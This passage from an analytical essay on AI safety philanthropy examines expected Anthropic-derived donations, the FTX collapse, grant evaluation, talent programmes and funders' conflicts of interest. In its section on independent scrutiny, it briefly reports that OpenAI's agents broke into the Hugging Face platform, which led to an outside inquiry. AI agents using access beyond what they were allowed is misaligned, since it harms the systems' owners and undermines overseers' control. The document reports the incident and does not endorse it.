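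Very little of this is cash yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to 365. Those periods end in mid-May and mid-November 2027, though some shares could be released earlier, depending on when the company reports its results. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

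Some shares had reached charities before the listing. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that employees donated stock in August and that Anthropic matched it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares, then worth about $2 billion. Canelakes warns that shares in donor-advised funds can take longer to reach working charities, because donors don't have to pay out each year.

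The founders also have some cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth over $280 million at the listing, but the sales don't commit them to donating the proceeds. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the dates, amounts or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for its grants. In November the company separately promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help poor or homeless people, and a toy programme.

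A charity that wants to hire in January 2027 therefore can't rely on most of this money. A donor with cash could pay for that hire while funding is still scarce.

### Spending early or preparing to spend

If billions of dollars arrive in 2027 and 2028, an ordinary research grant made then will compete with far more money than the same grant today, which is a reason to make good grants now. Preparing to use that money becomes more valuable as its arrival gets closer, because a new organisation needs years to find a leader, hire staff and learn what it is good at.

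*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants. Manifund's forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026 works out to between $31 million and $62 million per grantmaker. Another $2 billion a year would roughly double that, and grantmakers would have to make larger grants, check them less carefully, or leave money unspent.

Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its programme over the previous year or two. He added that when the organisation looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for money. Hiring more grantmakers would not be enough if they had nothing good to fund, though Hazell points out that grantmakers can create projects themselves, for example by recruiting founders.

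A small amount spent on preparation could do a lot of good. Suppose a funder spends $10 million to find and train 20 people who will each direct $20 million a year. If their choices do only 10% more good than the money would have done otherwise, the gain is worth $40 million a year. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on the later money arriving.

Some charities outside AI have already made this bet. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and offers a phone for about $15 to those without one. KSL reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, so that it could reach more people if donations grew. If the boom doesn't come, GiveDirectly can still use the phones, but an AI safety group that rents a large office and hires 50 people can't cut its costs as easily.

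Berger has said that Coefficient wants to spend faster because he expects money from others. A donor who accepts his forecast should mostly do the same, and should favour projects that would help the field absorb more money but be worthwhile even without it. Training grantmakers and research managers fits that description better than building an organisation that needs ten times today's budget.

### When the money disappears

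The field has already lost one very large donor it had planned around. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a programme called the Future Fund. It opened in February 2022 with a goal of giving away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had recommended about $132 million in funding.

Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably fail to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. The bankrupt company could also try to recover grants it had already paid, in order to repay its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to return about $27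 million.

A donor who had kept some money back could have rescued good projects that had lost their funding. She could have seen that one man's fortune, mostly in cryptocurrency, paid for a large part of the field, though she could not have known when it would crash. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

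AI money carries less risk of fraud, as far as anyone knows, but much of it comes from a few companies whose shares rise and fall together. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. If investors lose faith in AI, many of the field's funders will become poorer at the same time.

They nearly did so in Anthropic's first week as a public company. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) linked the fall to the industry's debts, rising costs, and election results that made stricter regulation likelier. On 25 November the shares hit a low 34% below their opening price six days earlier, then rose 64% over the next eight days. A worse fall would not be unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a Truist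 study of 32 of the largest listings, in which more than half lost at least 50% at some point in their first year.

Berger's forecast also depends on how OpenAI does. By early December, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI could still list, but a high price is now less certain.

Funders can limit the damage from a fall in AI share prices by selling enough shares to cover each grant at the time they promise it. If a funder promises $100 million over three years and keeps the money in AI shares that lose half their value, it will have to break its promise or cancel other grants. A charity can protect itself by keeping a year's costs in reserve and finding at least one donor whose money comes from another industry.

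### Holding shares that rise with AI

Some donors invest in AI companies so that they will have the most money if AI advances quickly, a strategy called mission hedging. If rapid progress makes safety work urgent, their shares will have risen when there is the most work to fund. They lose money if progress stalls, but they also need less of it then.

Suppose AI will progress either quickly or slowly over the next five years, with equal odds. A dollar in AI shares becomes $3 if progress is fast and 50 cents if it is slow. A dollar in a broad fund becomes $1.75 either way, which is also the average for AI shares. The table shows the expected good from one dollar invested today, where 1 unit is the good a dollar does in the case where money is needed less.

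| When a dollar does most good | AI shares | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|
| Equally useful in both cases | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Four times as useful if progress is fast | 6.25 | 4.4 |
| Four times as useful if progress is slow | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Most donors who didn't make their money in AI are probably closer to the third row, because many of the field's other funders already own AI shares. If progress is fast and the companies prosper, Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation will have far more to give, and there may be no good projects left for another dollar to fund. If AI shares collapse, projects will lose their backers, and a dollar from elsewhere will be unusually valuable. A donor who was the field's only funder would probably be in the second row.

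Share prices are also an imperfect measure of danger. Anthropic's shares fell in November because investors worried about debt, regulation and cheaper competitors, none of which means that AI has stopped improving. If cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, overtook the leading companies' models, the technology could become more dangerous while the donor's shares lost value.

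The calculation that valued a saved dollar at 1.17 also assumed that AI shares return 30% whether or not the deadline arrives. But they might earn most of their return in the years when it does. Suppose they quadruple if transformative AI comes this year, a 10% chance, and stay flat if it doesn't. Their average return is still 30%, but the donor can use the money only if they stay flat. A dollar kept for a year is worth 0.90 of a dollar spent now, less than the 0.945 she would get from an ordinary investment at 5%.

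Mission hedging works only if the shares rise early enough for the donor to sell them and for someone to use the money. A donor with a small AI holding and no AI income could reasonably keep it as a hedge. An Anthropic employee who plans to fund AI safety already depends on one share price for most of her future gifts, so she would do better to sell some of her shares as soon as the lock-up allows.

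## What the money pays for and what is known of its results

Most AI safety grants pay for technical research, policy work, training people and founding organisations, or independent scrutiny of AI companies. A grant makes the world safer only if it sets off a series of steps, and the later steps mostly depend on people the donor doesn't pay.

| Use of the money | Recent example | How it should reduce the risk |
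|---|---|---|
| Technical research | More than $30 million in commitments to FAR.AI (2025) | Researchers find weaknesses in AI systems, or ways to fix them, and developers change how they build and test models |
| Policy and governance | $2.3 million from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (2025) | Specialists work out proposals, officials or companies adopt them, and someone enforces them |
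| Training and new organisations | $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving to BlueDot Impact (2025) | People take courses, find jobs or start organisations, and do useful work that nobody else would have done |
| Independent scrutiny | More than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research (2026) | Outside experts gain access to a company's systems or records, find out what went wrong, and persuade the company or a government to act |

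### Where each use is most likely to fail

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), named five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of the money may have come from Coefficient Giving, since Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from funders' sites, lists a grant from it of $28.7 million over three years.

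FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, support at least 20 fellows a year, and start a team to develop ways to check AI developers' safety claims. By 2028 it aims to make three to five major technical breakthroughs and influence the safety standards of leading AI companies.

The weakest step is getting developers to use the research. FAR.AI has shown that even superhuman AI systems can have critical vulnerabilities, but a company that learns of one may have no fix or may not want to delay a product. FAR.AI also hopes its research could be as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback. That technique is an awkward model for safety research because it also made chatbots popular.

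According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute listed eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, the largest of which was $2.3 million for policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Longview's public fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, supported groups that help train people for government work and arrange talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control.

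All this work depends on officials, who also have to listen to voters, companies and other lobbyists. A policy group can write an excellent proposal that fails because of an election. Even if the proposal becomes law, a dozen other groups may have asked for the same thing, so it is hard to tell whose work mattered.

BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses and makes small grants. The hardest step for its students is probably finding a job. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that highly selective hiring was keeping promising people out of the field, and that AI was raising hiring standards further by automating some of the work.

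If the number of jobs is fixed, a graduate who gets one takes it from another candidate, so the course adds only the difference between how well the two would do it. Founders can avoid this problem by creating new jobs. Manifund reports that the 50 attendees of BlueDot's five-day programme for founders have raised more than $10 million from other sources.

Redwood Research's work is an example of independent scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and other outside bodies, Stan reported. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped carry out the inquiry. Stan put Redwood's grant at $36 million. A few days later, Coefficient Giving announced the larger sum, which is for expansion over the next two years, so the inquiry can't be a result of the new money.

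Access is the weakest step. A donor can make sure qualified investigators are available, but unless the law requires an inquiry, the company decides whether to invite them and what to show them.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Some donors want to make protective technologies arrive before the dangers they guard against, a strategy called differential technological development. They can speed up the protective technology, slow down the dangerous one, or do both. Bostrom, for example, prefers faster progress on controlling AI and slower progress in AI hardware.

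Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in six years and a defence against it in eight, and each year of the gap carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The table shows how different research programmes would change the total risk during the gap.

| Effect of the research | Years without a defence | Risk during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9.8% |
| Defence arrives a year earlier | 1 | 5% |
| Both arrive a year earlier | 2 | 9.8% |
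| Defence arrives a year earlier, danger 18 months earlier | 2.5 | 12% |

In the last case, researchers would have made progress on the defence and still left the world in more danger. A donor therefore has to estimate how much a project speeds up each technology, which is harder than judging whether it helps with safety.

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a defender patch them or an attacker exploit them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, partly to study this problem. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks, help defenders more, and others, such as evading detection, help attackers more. It wants researchers to test whether further training can improve a model's defensive skills without improving its offensive ones much.

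Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, uses its fundraising page, *Donate*, to call for more investment in AI tools that help people reason, coordinate and reduce risks. Such tools could be useful long before anyone solves alignment. But they need capable models, so a donor who pays for them may also add to the demand for more powerful AI.

### People trained and papers published

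The easiest results to count are outputs, such as papers, trained people and new organisations. MATS says that its fellowship, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, trained 446 people in four years. These fellows helped write more than 150 papers, which other researchers have cited over 7,400 times. About 80% of the fellows now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field.

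Several evaluations examine what happened to participants after a programme. MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024 and ran a wider survey in 2025. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of people from nine fellowships. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* studied a programme in which small teams work with a mentor for a few weeks.

| Evaluation | Design | Sample | Main finding |
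|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | Alumni survey | 72 people, 46% of those from the first four programmes | 78% were doing alignment work |
| MATS, 2025 | Opt-in alumni survey | 123 people | Most reported working for an AI safety organisation |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | Review of alumni profiles by hand | More than 600 people | Around 80% still worked in AI safety, a preliminary figure |
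| Holton and Yagudin | Survey, plus tracking of participants | AI Safety Camp participants | 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers |

The low response rate makes the 2024 figure uncertain. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer its 2025 survey, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

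A bigger problem is that many of these people might have joined the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" could mean a small chance, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. But several alumni said MATS had led them to found organisations, and one wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without it.

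Respondents to the 2025 survey also described how MATS had helped. They mentioned better skills 32 times, and a stronger résumé, professional connections and mentors' references a combined 75 times. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only help one applicant beat another, unless it also helps employers choose the better one.

Some alumni may be making AI more capable, so where they work matters too. The 2025 survey lists all 18 respondents in one cohort under frontier AI companies, and 94% of them also under AI safety organisations. These categories overlap too much to show how many alumni do safety work at those companies and how many build more powerful models.

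AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the study of their programme from Arb Research, where Holton and Yagudin worked. Arb's directors had taken part in the programme and had friends in the field, which the report disclosed. Using a preliminary estimate from the study, AI Safety Camp told donors that it created one new researcher for every $12,000–30,000 of funding. That would be very cheap if those people would not otherwise have become researchers.

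To find out whether it works, a programme would need a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. Those that considered what would have happened without the programme only asked participants. The audit put spending on such programmes at $70 million or more, and noted that one organisation, Kairos, had just raised $50 million on the strength of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Most of these programmes are small, though, and their staff have no training in evaluation.

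Suppose a fellowship spends $4 million on 100 people and 80 of them end up working in AI safety. The cost appears to be $50,000 for each person who entered the field. But if 60 out of 100 equally promising people would have entered it without the fellowship, the program added only 20 people, at $200,000 each.

MATS could use its own records to make a reasonable estimate of what its fellowship adds. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made around 120 offers. Many who just missed an offer must have been almost as strong as those who just got one, so following both groups for a few years would show much of the fellowship's effect. Some of the rejected applicants would join other fellowships, so the comparison would understate the benefit of MATS over no fellowship at all.

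### What became of 23 early grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, evaluated 23 of the fund's grants, worth $803,650, from two rounds held at least two years earlier. Sempere searched for public information about each project and judged how it had gone, but left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
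| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but said it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table gives a somewhat higher rate. Even if all six grants with little information failed, 11 of the 23, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. A lack of public information doesn't prove failure, because some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

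One grant paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The nine videos he made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 to 30 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. But the value of the videos depends mostly on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more widely, and Sempere could not tell whether they had.

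The evaluation was quick and relied on one person's judgement. It compared each project with what Sempere expected of it, so a small project that went to plan counts the same as a large one that did. For a hits-based funder, the size of the best result matters more than the number of successes. The most useful finding may be that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better, which could help funders choose grantees.

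Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a study. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explained that other funders had entered the field, that the managers had other valuable things to do, and that some of their favourite grants were legally complex. The announcement didn't assess what the grants had achieved, but it did say that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which is why the successor has a new name and must earn its own reputation.

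### Influence on laws and companies

Some results fall between publishing a paper and making the world safer, such as a new law, a change in how a company works, or a safety test that developers adopt. These are better evidence than a count of papers because they require someone outside the field to act.

Much of the evidence for influence on AI companies comes from the grantees. FAR.AI says its research has influenced safety practices at major AI laboratories, but its announcement doesn't name a practice that changed. Forethought goes into more detail. It says that:

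- its research fed into AI companies' plans, and it advises staff at some of them
- it was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second
- it led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, to found a venture capital fund for AI safety
- its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

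These are plausible signs of influence, and some would be easy to confirm by asking the people involved. But they are mostly changes in what other people study, recommend or fund. The influence would go further if the research led a company to adopt a particular safeguard and keep it when it became inconvenient.

Credit is also hard to divide when several funders support the same work. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has brought together £27 million for alignment research, with support from governments, AI companies and philanthropists. It has announced its first 60 awards. If a company adopts a method from one of those projects, each supporter could truthfully say that it helped pay for the work, and adding up those claims would count the same success several times.

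A convincing case that a grant had an effect would include the decision that changed, the people who made it, and what they would probably have done without the grant. A funder could ask them, though a company may prefer to say that it had already planned the change.

### Why no study can show that the risk has fallen

The kind of AI catastrophe these donors fear has not happened, and researchers can't compare this world with an otherwise identical one without the grants.

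Waiting for more data does little to show whether AI safety work has succeeded. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5% if the work has succeeded and 1% if it hasn't. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then 95.1% or 90.4%, respectively. Someone who began with even odds on whether the work had succeeded should, after ten safe years, raise the probability only from 50% to about 51%. That calculation concerns the whole field's effect, and the effect of a single grant that changes the odds by one in two million would be undetectable.

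Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but the number is hard to interpret. It could rise because AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because more people use them, or because donors have paid for better investigators, who find more incidents. Expert estimates of the risk could fall because a programme succeeded or because the experts changed their minds about something else.

The largest grants are also new. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026. Many of their outputs, let alone their intermediate results, are years away.

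### The historical argument

Without direct evidence, defenders of risky giving often turn to history. Coefficient Giving cites three cases:

- **Crop research.** The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the research behind the Green Revolution, which Coefficient says people now credit with saving about a billion people from starvation.
- **The contraceptive pill.** Katharine McCormick funded research on contraception that was unproven and that most of the medical establishment avoided.
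- **The polio vaccine.** The nonprofit March of Dimes supported Jonas Salk's work despite scientists' doubts, and he developed the first effective vaccine.

In Coefficient's account, the philanthropists funded research when others were reluctant to, in two of the cases against expert opinion. Their money may have been essential, but scientists still had to make the discoveries, and farmers, companies and governments had to get the crops, pills and vaccines to people who needed them. If another laboratory would have produced a polio vaccine five years later, the March of Dimes should get credit for five years of protection, not for every case prevented since.

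Coefficient reasons that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still have done a great deal of good per dollar. This is true of portfolios that contained a success, but a donor choosing projects today needs to know how often portfolios like theirs contain one. Three successes out of 30 similar attempts would be a 10% success rate, but three out of 3,000 would be 0.1%. A list of famous successes doesn't show how many attempts were made, because few people write histories of foundations whose research led nowhere.

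Coefficient also observes that philanthropic successes often came from unconventional bets. That could be true even if conventional bets were the better choice. Suppose that 95 out of 100 bets were unconventional, and that they produced nine of the ten successes. Then about 9% of the unconventional bets succeeded, compared with one of the five conventional bets, or 20%.

The cases show that philanthropists can help produce enormous benefits from ideas that experts doubt. They are a less helpful guide to AI safety, because donors there have no measure of results comparable to crop yields or the number of polio cases.

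### Coefficient's own successes and disappointments

Coefficient Giving names some of its own results, including failures.

| Work | Result, according to Coefficient | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods for designing proteins, at David Baker's laboratory (from 2017) | Tools that now underpin the field and helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024 | How much later the tools would have come without the grants |
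| Campaigns to allow more housing | Reforms in California and New York City | How many homes the reforms will add, and how much the campaigns contributed |
| Campaigns against cages for hens (from 2016) | Promises from over 2,700 companies, and better lives for more than 250 million birds a year | Whether companies will keep all their promises |
| Gene drives, genetic changes that could spread through wild mosquitoes and reduce malaria | Scientific progress, but no lives saved yet | Whether the method will work outside the laboratory |
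| Advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19 | Early momentum, but legislators never authorised most of the proposed money | Whether the work made later reforms easier |

Coefficient adds that many of its scientific projects end without advancing their field much, and that some never finish. This admission is useful, but the page doesn't give the number of grants in each group or the money spent on them, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it either.

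None of the three successes is an AI safety grant, although one used AI to advance biology. Pandemic preparedness is the closest of the five to preventing a global catastrophe, and it was a disappointment. This proves little about AI safety, where some of Coefficient's grants may have done well by measures it didn't list. But it does mean Coefficient's best evidence for risky giving comes from causes whose results people can see.

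Almost a decade ago, Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a systematic way to measure its results. Hurford worried that the famous success stories might reflect survivorship bias, and that a funder with poor judgement might do no better than one that chose at random. He suggested taking the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, estimating the good done by their biggest successes, and dividing it by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, he would be "pretty convinced" by hits-based giving.

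He offered $1,500 for an answer. In March 2017, after a volunteer came forward, he and a colleague replaced the plan with a more detailed one and raised the payment to $2,000. The volunteer would compare five funders that made risky bets with five that relied on evidence, and describe four large grants from each. The two organisers would then judge all 40 grants without knowing which funder had made each one.

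This design would have left out small grants altogether, and probably most outright failures, because the volunteer was to choose only from each funder's ten largest grants. From those, the volunteer was to pick two that seemed likely to have had the highest impact and two that seemed average.

The project stopped in August 2017 because there wasn't enough data. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

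A smaller study would be easier today. Manifund counts 189 grants from 2025 on the public list of Coefficient's main AI fund. An outside evaluator could draw 50 of them at random, record what each grantee promised, and check the results in 2028 and 2030. Choosing the grants before anyone knows the results would prevent survivorship bias. Coefficient would have to supply the grants missing from the list. The study could show how often grantees deliver what they promise and how often others adopt their work. It could not measure whether the grants reduced the risk of catastrophe, and Hurford accepted from the start that the value of work on existential risk might never be known.

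## Conflicts of interest and accountability

Nobody can measure whether an AI safety grant has made a catastrophe less likely, so much depends on the donors' judgement. Many donors made their money in technology, and a growing share of the funding comes from the companies whose work the donors hope to make safer.

### How wealth can bend judgement

A donor who owns shares in an AI company loses money if a new law or a safety delay lowers the share price. The evidence is so thin that honest people can disagree about the law, so she may find it easier to believe the conclusion that costs her less, even if she never consciously weighs her loss against the danger.

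Giving the shares to a charity doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. If a delay cut the value of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than it pledged to grant in the year from March 2026. Its directors could unselfishly object to the delay because the money would have paid for medical research.

A donor's business can also influence which solutions appeal to him. Sam Altman helped pay for a study of unconditional cash payments, which found that recipients spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom in their choices about work and housing. Observer reports that he now believes in a universal basic income less strongly than he once did. He has suggested "universal basic compute" instead, in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model to use, sell or give away. Most of Altman's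 fortune comes from other startups, so he may have little to gain directly. The idea may be good, but the head of an AI company is poorly placed to judge it.

Personal ties can matter as much as shareholdings. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, so a charity that warned about AGI had helped raise money for the first company with the stated aim of building it.

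Grantmakers change employers too. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, according to Manifund. Nothing suggests he did anything improper. But a grantmaker who hopes for a job like that has a reason not to offend OpenAI, even without owning its shares.

### Who holds the shares

Funders have tried several ways to deal with these conflicts. The table compares four of them.

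| Arrangement | Who holds the AI shares | Reported value | Who gains if the shares rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | $130 billion (October 2025) | The Foundation's own programmes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | A nonprofit vehicle | $500 million (November 2025) | Causes the couple choose to support |
| Coefficient Giving's new investments | The Against Malaria Foundation | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027 | Bed-net campaigns |
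| Astralis Foundation's donation rules | No AI company or employee may donate | Not applicable | Any of its donors who own AI shares |

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest connection to the technology. It holds a 26% stake in OpenAI and, Olson notes, has the power to appoint the company's board. A charity can therefore, in principle, stop OpenAI from doing something dangerous, which no outside donor could do with a grant. This removes one common problem with companies, which is that the people in control have a duty only to the shareholders.

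The Foundation and the company have the same chair, Bret Taylor, who would be on both sides of any dispute between them. Observer reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the Foundation's AI resilience programme, and that Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads its work with civil society. They know the technology well but may find it hard to see their former colleagues' work as a threat.

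The Foundation's record as a donor is short. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, a March 2026 Associated Press report, the nonprofit had expenses of $51 million in 2018 but only $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it made $7.6 million in grants. It later pledged $25 billion with no time frame and $1 billion over one year.

By late September 2026, the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports cited by Manifund. The one-year goal counts approved agreements, so the Foundation could meet it long before paying out $1 billion. The payments so far are 0.8% of the $25 billion and about 0.15% of the stake. Private foundations must spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, and 5% of the stake would be $6.5 billion. A new foundation needs time to hire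 staff and find good projects, and it can't easily sell so many shares before OpenAI is listed. But as long as it keeps the shares, its ability to do good depends on OpenAI's success.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the WTOP report, thinks people pay too much attention to the money. He considers it equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders intended. If he is right, the Foundation's decisions about the company matter at least as much as its grants, and tax filings contain very little about those decisions.

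Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have a much smaller conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI.

The move means that any gains from Anthropic's success go to the couple's philanthropy rather than to them personally. At $500 million, the stake equaled about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation combined. It is probably worth well over $1 billion now, since Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.4 trillion at the price of its November listing. Selling the shares in 2025 would have ended the conflict, but the couple's causes would have missed most of that gain.

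Coefficient Giving went further with a policy it announced in October 2026. It expects to invest in several for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, because some of the most important work takes place there. By default, it will immediately donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither Coefficient nor the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, would normally have a financial interest in the companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent.

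The policy applies to future investments, so it doesn't seem to cover the older Anthropic stake. It also leaves a subtler conflict. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was giving $212 million to the same malaria charity. If the donated shares later bring in $100 million, Coefficient could cut its own grants to the charity by that amount and spend the money on something else. Even if it doesn't, another $100 million would save about 18,000 lives at GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 each, and Coefficient cares about those lives. Giving the shares to a charity whose work it didn't value would reduce the conflict, but few donors would want to do that.

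Astralis is stricter about its funding and refuses donations from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties that are active in AI policy. Those companies therefore can't threaten to withdraw support if Astralis funds a critic. Manifund reports that more than a dozen donors in several countries contribute to the pooled fund, and that Astralis says none of them dominates.

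The rule screens donors by where they work, which is an imperfect guide to what they own. As Manifund describes it, the rule would exclude a junior engineer at Anthropic but not an outside investor with a large holding in the company. Asking donors to disclose any large AI holdings would close that gap. The rule also excludes the stock that Anthropic's employees have pledged. Astralis can manage without that money at its present size, but if every AI safety funder adopted the rule, the field would lose much of the new money it expects.

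### One dominant funder

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the $566 million that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025, and it expects to supply 54% of the total in 2026.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the total and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. By Manifund's figures, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, although the full table has thirteen rows. Both figures are probably too high, because Moskovitz also gives through two of the other funders.

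If one funder is this large, its mistakes affect the whole field, and an organisation it turns down may have no other source of funding. Researchers may also avoid criticising it for fear of losing grants, though this is hard to prove because people who keep quiet for that reason rarely say so.

A charity can protect itself by limiting how much it takes from any one source. GiveWell caps the support it accepts from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. If AI safety groups did the same, other donors would have to give four dollars for every dollar from Coefficient. Those donors expect to give about $850 million in 2026, so Coefficient could give at most $213 million, and the field's total would fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.06 billion. GiveWell's cap doesn't apply to the much larger sums that Coefficient gives to the charities GiveWell recommends.

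Coefficient's defenders can argue that it dominates because other donors stayed away, and that giving less would hardly help. But if the new donors it hopes to attract followed its recommendations, they would share the cost without adding a second opinion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions more widely, because its funders can back different evaluators.

### A narrow culture

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called AI safety a "near-monoculture" in 2023. Campos and Schiff trace the field's ideas to three overlapping movements. Transhumanists hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, often by putting numbers on their beliefs, and much of their culture developed around the online forum LessWrong. Effective altruists apply similar reasoning to charity. Early donors came from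 the same circles as the researchers they funded, and Open Philanthropy's money later gave effective altruism a great deal of influence.

Campos and Schiff credit the culture with openness to inconvenient truths and high standards for argument, and its members took AI risk seriously years before most academics did. But the field did much of its work outside universities, on forums without formal peer review, where a shared assumption can last a long time if the people best placed to question it never read them.

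People in the field also disagree sharply. Some think AI companies that care about safety are valuable allies, while others think those companies have done the most to speed up the danger. Some want to use language models to automate safety research, while others want governments to halt the development of advanced AI. These disagreements weaken the charge of monoculture, but most of them are about how to prevent a catastrophe, not whether preventing one should be the priority.

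Effective altruism is also common at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement. If their employees give to the charities they already know, Anthropic's wealth could bring the field much more money without making it more varied.

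### Private money and public policy

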